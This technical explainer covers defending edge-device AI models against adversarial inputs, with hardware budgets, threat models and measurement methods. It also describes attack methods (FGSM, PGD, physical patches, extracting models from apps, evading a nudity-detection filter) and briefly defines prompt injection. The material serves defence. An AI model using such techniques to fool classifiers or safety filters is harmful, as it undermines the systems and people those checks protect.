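# Deploying adversarial defences on edge devices, smartphones and the Internet of Things

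## How AI runs on a device and how inputs can attack it

An edge device runs a machine-learning model at or near the source of its data. Examples include a phone, a security camera, a vehicle computer and a microcontroller inside a door lock. Engineers usually train the model on large servers, then compress it to fit the device. Running the trained model on new data is called inference. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for doing this locally: answers come faster, the network carries less traffic, and private data stays where it is. But the device's processor, memory and battery limit what it can run, and a defence has to share them with the model it protects.

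An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or arranged to make a model give a wrong output. In one early demonstration, researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs, and a vision model misread the signs. Edge devices are hard to protect against such inputs because a camera takes in whatever is in front of it and anyone can buy the device and study it.

### One camera frame, from sensor to action

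Suppose a small delivery robot has to stop for people. Its camera produces a 1920 × 1080 colour frame, and a model has to decide whether a person is in it. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the software and hardware that handle such a frame on a smartphone into four layers, and the same division works for a robot.

At the input interface, code fetches the frame from the camera (on Android, through a library called CameraX), shrinks it to the size the model expects, say 224 × 224 pixels, and rescales the colour values from 0–255 to 0–1. The result is a tensor, an array of numbers in a fixed shape.

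The device processes those numbers using a model file, which contains the network's structure, its learned weights, the input shape it accepts and the labels it can return. The file format depends on the software that will run it. LiteRT uses .tflite, Core ML uses .mlmodel and ExecuTorch uses .pte. Developers often quantize the weights first, for example by storing each in 8 bits instead of the 32 used in training.

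Inference runtimes, such as LiteRT, Core ML and ExecuTorch, are the third layer. The runtime loads the model file, reserves memory for intermediate results and assigns each operation to the main processor, the graphics chip or a neural accelerator. This assignment depends partly on which operations the accelerator supports. A defence built from unusual operations may therefore run on the main processor even if the device has a fast accelerator.

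Hardware isolation, the fourth layer, can put a boundary around the frame's processing rather than adding a step to it. The computation may run in the ordinary environment, inside a trusted execution environment (an area that the main operating system cannot read or change), or partly in each. In every case, the runtime returns a score for each label, the application selects the label with the highest score, and the control code brakes or drives on. None of these steps distinguishes scores for a manipulated frame from scores for an unaltered one.

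Some devices can pass frames straight from the image processor to the neural accelerator. The STM32N6, a recent microcontroller, can do this, according to STMicroelectronics' *STM32N657A0* product page. This saves time and energy but removes the convenient point at which software could clean the image.

### What middleware adds

The robot's navigation program and its video recorder may need the same frames as the person-spotting model. Middleware, shared software between the operating system and the applications, means that each program doesn't need its own connection to the camera. In ROS 2, a middleware for robots, one program publishes frames under a name, called a topic, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives them. ROS 2's *About Topics* describes the exchange as anonymous, with any number of publishers and subscribers. ROS 2 sends the data through an underlying, interchangeable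 transport, often one that follows the DDS standard. RTI's *ROS 2* page explains that DDS lets developers set delivery rules for unreliable connections.

A filter between the camera and the topic runs once per frame and protects every subscriber, but a rogue program that manages to publish on the topic can send false frames to all of them.

Apps on a phone can also share a model. On Android, a system service called AICore hosts Gemini Nano, Google's language model for phones. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation, AICore updates the model, runs it on the phone's accelerators, applies safety checks and isolates each request from the others. Sharing also means that each app doesn't have to ship its own copy, according to AI Engineer's notes on a 2026 talk by the Android specialists Florina Muntenescu and Oli Gaymond. App developers get the safety checks without having to build them,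 but have little control over them. Developers who want to retrain a model against attacks have to supply their own, for instance through LiteRT.

### Four classes of device

How much defence a device can carry depends first on its hardware. The table's example of a microcontroller is the STM32N6. STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6* overview gives an average efficiency of 3 trillion operations per second per watt, so the accelerator would use about 0.2 W at its full speed of 0.6 trillion operations per second. The camera, the main core and any external memory use additional power. The figures for embedded graphics boards, which are small computers built around a graphics chip, come from NVIDIA's table for its Jetson Orin family. A gateway is a computer that serves several devices on one site. Gateways vary a great deal, and NVIDIA's Jetson T4000 serves here as an example of a powerful one.

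| Class | Example | Memory | Power | Accelerator, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | STM32N6 | 4.2 MB on the chip | about 0.2 W (accelerator only) | 0.6 trillion |
| Embedded graphics board, small | Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | 8 GB | 7–25 W | 67 trillion |
| Embedded graphics board, large | Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 64 GB | 15–60 W | 275 trillion |
| Smartphone | recent high-end phone | roughly 8–16 GB, shared by all apps | a few watts for long tasks | built into the main chip, e.g. Apple Neural Engine or Qualcomm Hexagon |
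| Gateway | Jetson T4000 | 64 GB | 40–70 W | up to 1,200 trillion, on 4-bit numbers |

The smartphone row is a rule of thumb, not a manufacturer's specification. A phone has as much memory as a small graphics board, but it has no fan, it runs on a battery, and the user's other apps use the same memory.

The device classes differ more in memory than in speed. The small graphics board has about 110 times the microcontroller's rated speed and about 1,900 times its memory. One uncompressed 1920 × 1080 colour frame takes 6.2 MB, more than the microcontroller's entire on-chip memory. Even the image shrunk to 224 × 224 takes 0.6 MB if a filter uses 32-bit numbers. That is a seventh of the chip's memory, not counting what the model needs.

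The figures in the speed column warrant some caution. NVIDIA has announced a successor to the small board, due in the first half of 2027. Hardware Compass' *Bemutatkozott az NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 2 modul* (2026) lists it with 8 GB of memory, a 40 W power rating and a peak speed of 78 trillion operations per second, which it describes as double its predecessor's. That is only 16% more than the 67 trillion in NVIDIA's current table, so the two figures probably count operations differently. Peak speeds can show that a defence is too demanding for a device, but confirming that it will run well enough requires a measurement on the device itself.

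### What counts as an adversarial input

The standard definition fits on one line:

**C(x + d) ≠ C(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε**

Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers (150,528 of them for a 224 × 224 colour image). The classifier C takes such a list and returns a label. The attacker's change, d, is a list of the same length, added to x entry by entry. ‖d‖ is the size of that change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. The line describes a change no bigger than ε that makes C return a different label.

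The size of a change to an input can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a big change to a few entries if the rest hardly change. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses the ℓ∞ norm with a common benchmark's limits of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets each one change by up to four steps, which most people would not see.

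The definition in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) also requires that a human observer still give the altered image its original label. Researchers cannot put a human observer inside an optimization loop, so they limit the size of the change to ε and assume that the observer's label would stay the same. This substitute is convenient but rather narrow. A model that withstands every change up to 4/255 may still fail at 16/255, and the bound does not cover stickers, which change a few pixels completely but leave a stop sign legible.

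The same formula applies to sound, where x is the samples of a recording. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an attack that makes a speech recognizer transcribe a barely altered recording as any text the attacker chooses. The formula fits written text less well, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 4/255.

### The attacks that experiments use

During training, software computes a loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is, and a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the input instead. This gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the model's output more wrong.

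The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) changes the input in a single step. It sets the perturbation d = ε · sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so every pixel moves by the full allowance ε in the direction that increases the loss. The attack takes little compute because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model, but it is fairly weak.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, PGD reduces the change to ε. PGD finds adversarial inputs that a single step misses, so good results against FGSM alone are weak evidence that a defence is robust.

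The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change d to an input x that makes the model return the wrong label. Roughly, it minimizes ‖d‖ + c · f(x + d), where f is a penalty that falls to zero once the label is wrong and c sets the balance between the two terms. Experiments mostly use the ℓ2 version. The attack's result is how far the input had to move before the label changed.

All three need the gradient, which requires white-box access to the model. Fenaux and colleagues consider that unrealistic against most systems, because their owners guard the weights closely. Their argument is weaker for edge devices, because an attacker may be able to buy the device and extract the model from it. An attacker without white-box access can use a black-box attack, which involves sending inputs and watching the outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 of these queries, according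 to NIST. The attacker can also train a substitute model, craft inputs that fool it, and rely on the same inputs fooling the real one.

A physical patch is a printed or projected pattern placed in the camera's view. The attacker doesn't try to make it invisible, but limits its area and can use any colours within it. Because the pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, the attacker optimizes it over many simulated views at once, a technique called expectation over transformation. Researchers have printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition, and the survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues lists attacks that use clothing, projected light and sound. For a camera on a robot or a wall, a patch is often the more plausible threat because the attacker only needs a printer, whereas adding a faint perturbation d to live frames requires having already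 broken in between the sensor and the model.

Prompt injection is the equivalent of an adversarial example for language models. An attacker places text or an image in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The attacker doesn't need to compute gradients or keep changes within a limit ε, because the attack can be an ordinary sentence.

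### Three kinds of defence

Research on AI that runs on devices has neglected defences against adversarial attacks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues surveyed 71 peer-reviewed works about on-device inference from 2019 to 2025. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers dealt with them. Half of the defences protected the model against theft. System builders therefore have to borrow from general research on vision models, where researchers often assume that a large graphics card is available.

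An **input filter** changes the input before it reaches the model, aiming to remove d and keep x. Simple filters use JPEG compression or a little random noise. Diffusion purifiers are more elaborate. They add noise and then use an image-generating model to remove it step by step. A filter needs no access to the model's weights and, as *Keep It Real* (2025) points out, should work however the model itself has been hardened. But it also runs on harmless inputs and can remove details that the model needs. Diffusion can take hundreds of steps per image, which *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) calls impractical for real-time use on a device.

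A worse problem with filters that need little computation is that an attacker can plan for them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested this on images of web-shop pages meant for AI agents. With one JPEG setting as the filter, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about it, but 8.3% under an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. With added noise as the filter, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The samples were small, but the uncertainty ranges for the two attacks do not overlap for either filter.

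**Detecting the attack.** A detector labels an input as suspicious and leaves the response to another component. It does not alter harmless inputs, and it can monitor a model that nobody can retrain. However, it cannot supply the right answer. If the robot's detector flags a frame, the flag does not show whether a person is there, and the other component must decide whether to stop, take another frame or ask for help. Detection is also difficult. NIST cites work that bypassed ten detection methods, and a later result that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly.

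The main method of hardening a model is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while it learns and teach it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. Nearly all the extra work happens before deployment. On the device, a hardened model takes as long to process each frame as an ordinary model of the same size and structure, which is a large advantage where power is limited. Adversarial training protects best against the kinds of attack used in training, and *NADD* (2026) notes that protection is weaker against unseen ones.

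Defending a model usually lowers its accuracy on harmless inputs as well. Among the models that Fenaux and colleagues collected, undefended ones averaged 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and defended ones 87.7%. On ImageNet the averages were 75.8% and 71.7%. The defended and undefended models differ in design, so the gaps of about six and four points are only rough estimates of the accuracy lost by adding a defence.

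Randomized smoothing is a hardening method that comes with a proof. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent label, which guarantees that no change below a certain ℓ2 size can alter the answer. That size is typically smaller than a change people would notice, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). The device also has to run the model on every copy. If a model needs 10 milliseconds per frame, processing 100 copies one after another takes a second, and a moving robot will have changed position by then.

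## Deciding which attackers to defend against

No edge device has room for every defence, and a defence that stops one attacker may not stop another. A filter that removes faint noise, for instance, may leave a printed patch intact. Before choosing defences, a builder needs to know who might attack the product and what those attackers can reach. Huang and colleagues sort the attackers of phones into three types, and a builder can use the same types for other devices by making a list for each.

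The first attackers to consider are people who can influence the input, for example by walking past the camera, making a noise near the microphone or sending the phone a picture. These input-level adversaries do not alter the model or its software. Some know only what the device is for, while others know the model's weights.

The next step is to list everyone who can obtain or change the model file, including every customer, since each receives a copy. A model-level adversary may copy the file to study it, or rewrite some weights so that the device makes mistakes on ordinary inputs.

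The third list is for execution-level adversaries, who can watch or interfere with the model while it runs. They might read a decrypted model from memory or work out its structure from the device's power use. Huang and colleagues consider this practical on a phone that the attacker owns and has modified, but much harder on somebody else's.

The same person can be on several lists. In a typical attack on a vision model, the attacker studies a copy of the model at home, then has to get a crafted input in front of another person's device. Many defences address only what an attacker can know or only what they can deliver, so it helps to record the two separately for each attacker. Some attacks aim only to raise energy use or delay, rather than to cause a wrong answer.

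### How shipping a model exposes it

An attacker normally sees only the answers from a model that runs in the cloud. When a model ships inside an app, the attacker can install the app, unpack it and look for the model file, which is often easy to find because most developers use one of a few standard formats. Encrypting the file gives only limited protection, since the app has to decrypt the model to run it.

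Sun and colleagues (2021), cited in *NeuroDeX* (2025), found that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models. Models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did. Attackers could therefore obtain models from about 80% of the apps (41% plus 66% of the other 59%), though developers may have become more careful since. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a larger search, which extracted about 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. In that study, more advanced methods, such as reading models from memory, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

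An attacker who has the model file does not quite have white-box access, because runtimes such as LiteRT run a model forwards but do not compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD need. Researchers have found two ways around this.

One way to attack an app's model is to compute adversarial images on a similar model. Many developers start from a public network and retrain part of it on their own data. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, identified the public network behind an app's model, trained a similar model from it and used that to compute the images. They collected 63,112 Android apps and found models in 394. Of the 114 that didn't rely solely on Google's stock vision models, 53 had retrained a public network. The attack succeeded on 38 of those 53, or 72%. An attack counted as successful if images aimed at a chosen class fooled the app without a person noticing the change. In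 closer tests of three apps, the attack fooled a skin-cancer checker with 47 of 50 images, a traffic-sign reader with 38 of 50 and a banknote reader with 28 of 50.

The 72% applies only to apps built on public networks, not to all apps with AI. But the failed attacks are not very reassuring, because Huang and Chen attribute them to missing label files and a shortage of training images for rare tasks, rather than to any defence in the apps.

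The other way is to restore the gradients. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, built a tool that converts an inference-only model into an equivalent one that supports gradients. It converted 226 of 244 models from Android apps, while existing tools could convert 16. They then ran PGD on nine image classifiers, once using the converted model and once using a similar public model. With changes of up to 1.0 in the ℓ2 norm, attacks using the converted models succeeded 96–100% of the time, and those using the public models 2–41%. With changes a hundred times smaller, attacks using the converted models succeeded between 0.6% and 89% of the time, so a few classifiers withstood very small changes even from an attacker with gradients. A similar tool, described in *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022), found robustness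 faults in 56 of 100 commercial models.

A copy of the model from one device usually exposes the whole product line, because every customer gets the same model. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on a small neural network. The defences gave some protection against an attacker who knew nothing about the target's model, but once the attacker had a copy from an identical device, only retraining the network with different settings helped. Retraining for every device takes a lot of computation. Their alternative, which takes less, gives each user a differently altered model and reduced the success of such attacks by 49% on average.

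A single small network is weak evidence about defences in general. Still, the defence often ships in the same package as the model, so an attacker who unpacks it gets both. A builder should therefore plan for adaptive attacks by default. Custom encryption or an unusual runtime can prevent extraction, as Huang and colleagues point out, but the builder cannot know how long that protection will last.

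### Who controls what the model sees

An attacker who knows the model still has to get a crafted input into the device, and researchers disagree about how realistic that is. Huang and colleagues call the assumption that an attacker controls a phone's input "strong and less practical", because the user normally decides what goes in. They conclude that an exposed model doesn't necessarily make a system exploitable.

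Research on patches starts from the opposite assumption. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for driverless cars against an attacker who can stick or project patterns onto road signs, people and vehicles, but cannot alter the digital images. In the harder of its two settings, the attacker also knows the whole defence except for the random numbers it draws while running. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), the attacker wears a patch to evade a surveillance camera, having designed it with full knowledge of one model and expecting it to work on others.

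Both sides can be right, because they have different products in mind. Someone who photographs a mole to find out whether it is dangerous chooses the picture and wants a correct answer. A stranger could interfere only by breaking into the phone, and would then have easier ways to do harm. With a street camera, the people in front of it supply the input, and some of them would gain from a mistake. Designers of any product need to establish whether the person who supplies the input could benefit from a wrong answer.

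Some phone software processes input that an attacker can choose. Google Messages, for example, uses the Android service SafetyCore to detect images containing nudity, then blurs them and warns the user, but the sender chooses the image. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) of Skyld AI showed that they could extract the model from a phone and alter images to evade detection.

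A patch in plain view does not always work either. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks that hide road signs on four commercial car models, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, a success rate of 6.7% compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But the other two were highly reliable, so a particular car may be badly exposed.

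Wang and colleagues think one reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. To hide the sign, a patch must then work at every moment when the car might detect it. Suppose there are 20 such moments and the patch works 90% of the time, independently at each. The probability that it hides the sign throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. A fake that works only 10% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of working at least once in 20 tries. Real video frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. But when Wang and colleagues took memory into account for published attacks with success rates of roughly 50–90%, some of those rates fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

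Hiding a person from a surveillance camera in one frame may achieve little if the system follows people over time, and tests on ordinary colour cameras are little guide to systems that also use thermal ones (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*). Attackers have adapted to both tracking and thermal cameras, for example with clothing designed to fool colour and thermal cameras at once. A test should therefore judge an attack's success over a whole event, such as one car driving past, and use all the product's sensors.

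### Three devices, worked through

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's July 2026 guidance on AI at the network edge ends with a "1 device" exercise, in which the reader picks one real device and answers four questions about it. The table gives answers for three imagined products.

| Question | Street camera that reads number plates | Phone app that checks identity documents | Microcontroller that listens for machine faults |
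|---|---|---|---|
| What does it decide on its own? | Which number to record, and whether to raise an alert | Whether a passport looks genuine and matches the applicant's face | Whether a motor sounds faulty and should stop |
| What inputs influence the decision? | Everything in view, including light and weather | Pictures that the applicant supplies | Sound near the motor |
| What happens if it fails or someone compromises it? | A wanted car gets through, or an innocent owner gets the blame | A fraudster opens a bank account in another person's name | The motor breaks down, or production stops for nothing |
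| What is the fallback? | An officer checks the picture | The bank's server or a clerk checks again | A heat cut-out and regular inspections |

The Centre recommends stronger detection, integrity controls and monitoring where inputs are weak or unvalidated. Safety mechanisms, network separation and human override come first where the consequences are severe and the fallback is poor. The four questions do not cover who might attack or what they know, so the builder has to add the three lists. The result should fit into one sentence stating what the attacker knows, what they can and cannot change, and what counts as success.

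**The street camera.** Any driver is a possible input-level adversary, and a driver can get hold of the model if the reader is open source or on general sale. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tested this case with a printed surround that leaves the plate itself uncovered. They had the weights of an open-source plate reader but no access to a working camera system. In the best conditions the surround reduced correct readings by 60%, and in 18% of cases a surround made for impersonation produced the false number they had chosen. The attack cost less than $100, and AI coding assistants wrote all the code. Each surround was specific to one car and one reader, and the tests used separate photographs, so a camera that combines several frames of a passing car might do better. Ordinary device security should deal with break-ins, which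 leaves the printed pattern as the main threat for an adversarial defence to handle:

> The attacker is a driver who has a copy of the plate-reading model but no access to the camera or its video. The driver may fix any printed pattern around the plate without covering it. The attack succeeds if the system reports a wrong number or no number after the car has driven past at a distance of 2 to 15 metres, by day or night.

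In the identity app, the user controls the input and may be the fraudster. The applicant takes the picture, has a copy of the model and controls the phone it runs on. On a modified phone, the applicant may be able to replace the camera's picture with a digital file, so changes too faint to survive printing become a realistic threat. Limiting the number of attempts does little to stop someone who can test images on their own copy of the model and submit only the one that works.

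The same applicant might skip the adversarial image altogether and change the app's answer from "rejected" to "accepted". No input filter or hardened model can prevent that. If the bank opens accounts on the app's word alone, it should fix this before paying for an adversarial defence on the phone. The app can still help honest customers by catching blurred pictures, but the decision belongs on the server. The test should therefore cover the whole process:

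> The attacker is an applicant who has extracted the app's model and fully controls the phone. They can submit any picture, printed or digital, and alter any result the app sends. The attack succeeds if the bank opens an account with a forged or stolen document within three attempts.

If a sensor listens to a motor for faults, an attacker could buy the same sensor and try to recover its model, which Huang and Chen consider possible on microcontrollers. Delivering the attack is harder because the attacker has to play a sound close to the motor, and anyone who can get that close could probably damage the motor directly. Few people would gain from fooling the sensor, apart from a saboteur who wants the breakdown to look like ordinary wear. Noise from a new machine nearby is more likely to cause mistakes than an attack.

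For this device, the heat cut-out matters more than an adversarial defence, provided that it works without the model. The priority would change if the sensor stood beside a public road, or if one false alarm could stop an entire production line. A modest test is still worthwhile, because it would also show how well the sensor copes with ordinary noise:

> The attacker is a visitor who has studied an identical sensor but cannot touch the motor or the installed device. The visitor can play any sound from a portable loudspeaker two metres away for ten minutes. The attack succeeds if the device misses a fault it would otherwise detect, or if the device stops a healthy motor.

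## Setting and measuring the budget for latency, memory, energy and false alarms

Once a builder knows which attacker to defend against, they decide how much time, memory and energy the defence may use, and how many false alarms are acceptable. They can rule out some defences with simple arithmetic before building them. The others need testing on a device that has been running long enough to get hot.

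### Delay and throughput

When stages run in series, their delays add:

**delay = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ**

In a pipeline, the stages work at the same time on different frames, like stations on an assembly line. Throughput, the number of frames finished per second, then depends on the slowest stage alone:

**throughput = 1 / (time taken by the slowest stage)**

A pipeline does not shorten the delay, because each frame still has to pass through every stage.

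In an invented example, a camera system must respond within 100 ms of receiving a frame. Its model takes 40 ms, and the builder wants to put a 30 ms filter in front of it.

| Arrangement | Delay per frame | Highest throughput | Meets the 100 ms deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In series, one frame at a time | 70 ms | 14.3 frames/s | Yes |
| Pipeline, filter on the main processor and model on the accelerator | 70 ms | 25 frames/s | Yes |
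| Pipeline, both on one shared accelerator | 140 ms | 14.3 frames/s | No |

With separate processors, the filter doesn't reduce throughput, because the model alone is limited to 25 frames a second. On a shared accelerator, pipelining adds delay without increasing throughput. Suppose the accelerator splits its time between filtering frame B and running the model on frame A, and starts the next pair when both are done. Each round takes 70 ms, and frame B needs two rounds, so its total delay is 140 ms. Filtering each frame and then running the model on it before starting the next gives the same throughput with a delay of 70 ms.

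A pipeline can also fall behind. If this camera takes 30 frames a second, a frame arrives every 33 ms, but the model finishes one only every 40 ms. If the frames queue, each waits 6.7 ms longer than the one before, and the sixth misses the deadline. The usual remedy is to process the newest frame and discard any older ones still waiting.

These figures exclude the time taken to move data between processors. One extra copy of every 6.2 MB camera frame moves 187 MB a second. In Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an engineer who works on phone models warns that data copies, memory allocation and the processing around a model can quickly add extremely high overhead. Two copies of 5 ms each would raise the delay in the example from 70 to 80 ms.

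### Defences that run only sometimes

Some defences check every input cheaply and do the expensive work only when something looks wrong, as AdROD does for driverless cars. Their average cost is:

**expected cost = constant part + trigger rate × extra part**

Suppose a 3 ms detector checks every frame and sends 5% of them to a 30 ms filter. The defence then takes an average of 3 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.5 ms per frame, compared with 30 ms for filtering every frame.

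That average is useful for estimating energy and heat, but a suspicious frame still takes 3 + 30 + 40 = 73 ms, which is the figure to compare with the deadline. An attacker who can make every frame look suspicious raises the trigger rate to 100%. The defence then adds 33 ms per frame, more than running the filter all the time would, so the worst case has to fit the budget too.

### Energy per input

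Energy per input is average power divided by the number of inputs processed per second. Marasini and Zhou (2026), in *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS*, ran a small object detector for 30 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 5, a palm-sized computer, without a fan. The computer drew 7.2 W and processed 12.3 frames a second, which is 0.59 J per frame. Limiting the processor's clock to 1.8 GHz instead of 2.4 GHz reduced this to 0.52 J and lowered the frame rate by only 1.4%, because at 2.4 GHz the processor kept overheating and slowing down.

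Those figures include the board's idle power, so they are right for estimating battery life but overstate the energy a computation adds. In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi 4 used 15.1 J to measure each cucumber, or 8.4 J after subtracting idle energy use. To find how much energy a defence adds, a builder can measure the device's energy use with and without it and take the difference.

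A filter that adds 2 W for 30 ms on each frame would use 0.06 J per frame, or 2,160 J an hour at ten frames a second. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) gives the capacity of the iPhone 17 Pro's battery as 55.6 kJ, so on that phone the filter would use about 4% of a full charge every hour.

With language models, energy also depends on the length of the answer. Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) measured a model that answers questions about images in *Seeing at the Edge*. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a request with a medium-sized image took about 2.8 J plus 0.56 J for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. On a Raspberry Pi 5 with a neural accelerator, it took 10.3 J plus 0.39 J per token. A guard model, which judges another model's inputs or outputs, might reply with a single token for "allow" or "block". At these rates, that reply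 would take about 3 J on the Jetson and 11 J on the Pi, while a 120-token explanation would take about 70 J and 57 J. Replying with one token instead of an explanation therefore saves far more energy than changing boards.

### False alarms

A false alarm takes up somebody's time or sets off an unnecessary response, such as braking. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 2,592,000 frames a day. If all of them are harmless, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises 25,920 false alarms a day. If a guard has time to check only five a day, the detector can flag only about two harmless frames in a million.

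Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real. Let p be the share of frames under attack, d the share of attacked frames that the detector flags, and f the false-alarm rate:

**share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)**

Suppose the camera faces one attack a day lasting ten seconds, or 300 frames. A detector with d = 90% and f = 1% raises 270 real alarms and about 25,900 false ones a day, so only 1% of its alarms are real. Catching every attacked frame would raise that share to 1.1%.

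Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring such a system. He also noted that the best time to get past a building's alarm is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

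Raising an alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row can greatly reduce false alarms if the detector's errors in different frames are independent. The detector then flags k harmless frames in a row with probability fᵏ, and k attacked frames in a row with probability dᵏ. In the table, which continues the example, every frame that completes a run of k flagged frames counts as an alarm.

| Suspicious frames required | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share real | Added wait |
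|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 25,900 | 270 | 1% | none |
| 2 | 259 | 242 | 48% | 33 ms |
| 3 | 2.6 | 217 | 99% | 67 ms |
| 4 | 0.03 | 195 | over 99.9% | 100 ms |

The 99% figure for three frames is a little too favourable, because all 217 real alarms come from the same attack. A guard who gets one message per incident would receive one real alarm and 2.6 false ones a day, so about 28% would be real. Requiring four frames would fix this, but waiting for them would alone take up the whole 100 ms deadline in the earlier example.

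Assuming that false alarms are independent is also optimistic, because a shiny van parked in front of the camera may look suspicious in every frame. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81% of harmless frames complete a run of three. That makes about 21,000 false alarms a day instead of 2.6.

Builders should count false alarms on continuous video from the intended site, not on shuffled photographs. Even if errors are independent from frame to frame, builders need about three million harmless frames with no alarms, or 28 hours of video at 30 frames per second, to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million.

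### Timing the whole system

Delay should be measured from the moment the frame arrives to the final decision, including time spent copying data. The report should give at least the median, within which half of all frames finish, and the 95th percentile, within which 95% finish. Suppose 94 frames in 100 take 70 ms and the other six take 150 ms. The median is 70 ms and the mean is about 75 ms, both under a 100 ms deadline, but the 95th percentile is 150 ms. Adding up the 95th percentiles of separate stages does not reliably give the 95th percentile of the total delay, because the stages may not be slow on the same frames.

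Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, describe a procedure that others can copy. They left each device for ten minutes in a room at about 22 °C, loaded the model, discarded one warm-up run and checked that the temperature was steady. Then they made 20 runs, one second apart. Discarding the first run matters because it may include loading the model. On a Raspberry Pi 5 with an accelerator, the first answer took 11.9 seconds to start and later ones took 1.3 seconds. If a device restarts often, its builder should also report the first run's delay.

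The test should also include whatever else the device normally runs. When Liao and colleagues kept every core of a Raspberry Pi's main processor busy with other work, a model generated text 45% more slowly on that processor and 12% more slowly on the neural accelerator. A defence on the main processor may therefore slow a model on the accelerator, even though the two seem to use separate hardware.

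### Heat

Phones and many small computers reduce their clock speed when they get hot (thermal throttling). Tummalapalli and colleagues measured its effect on two phones running a small language model. An iPhone 16 Pro's speed fell from 40.5 tokens a second to 23.7, a loss of 41.5%. A Galaxy S24 Ultra lost 15%, but the researchers had switched off its screen and chosen settings that kept it cooler. They tested only one phone of each type.

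If the filter and the model both lost 41.5% of their speed, the 70 ms delay in the earlier example would grow to 120 ms. To meet a 100 ms deadline on a hot device, they would have to finish in 58 ms on a cold one, which leaves only 18 ms for the filter.

How soon a phone slows down depends on the work. In *EnerInfer* (2026), a phone that started with its shell at 37 °C reached its temperature limit after 40 seconds of continuous inference at the highest clock speeds. Geyko and colleagues trained a language model on an iPhone 17 Pro for hours, a heavier task than most defences. The phone lost about half its speed, with half of that loss in the first six minutes, and its speed settled after 32 to 38 minutes. Every schedule of cooling breaks they tried completed less work per hour than running continuously.

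A one-minute benchmark can therefore be badly misleading, and 40 minutes is a safer minimum for a phone that will run its defence continuously. Outdoor devices may need longer tests at realistic temperatures. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran a language model on a Jetson AGX Orin in a chamber at 48 °C. The board first reduced its clock speed after 22 minutes, so a 20-minute test would have missed the slowdown. From 45 minutes onwards, users would have waited 2.4 times as long for the first token. The Raspberry Pi 4 in *CucumberVision at the Edge*, however, ran for 30 minutes without a fan at a room temperature of 21 °C and stayed 27 °C below its temperature limit.

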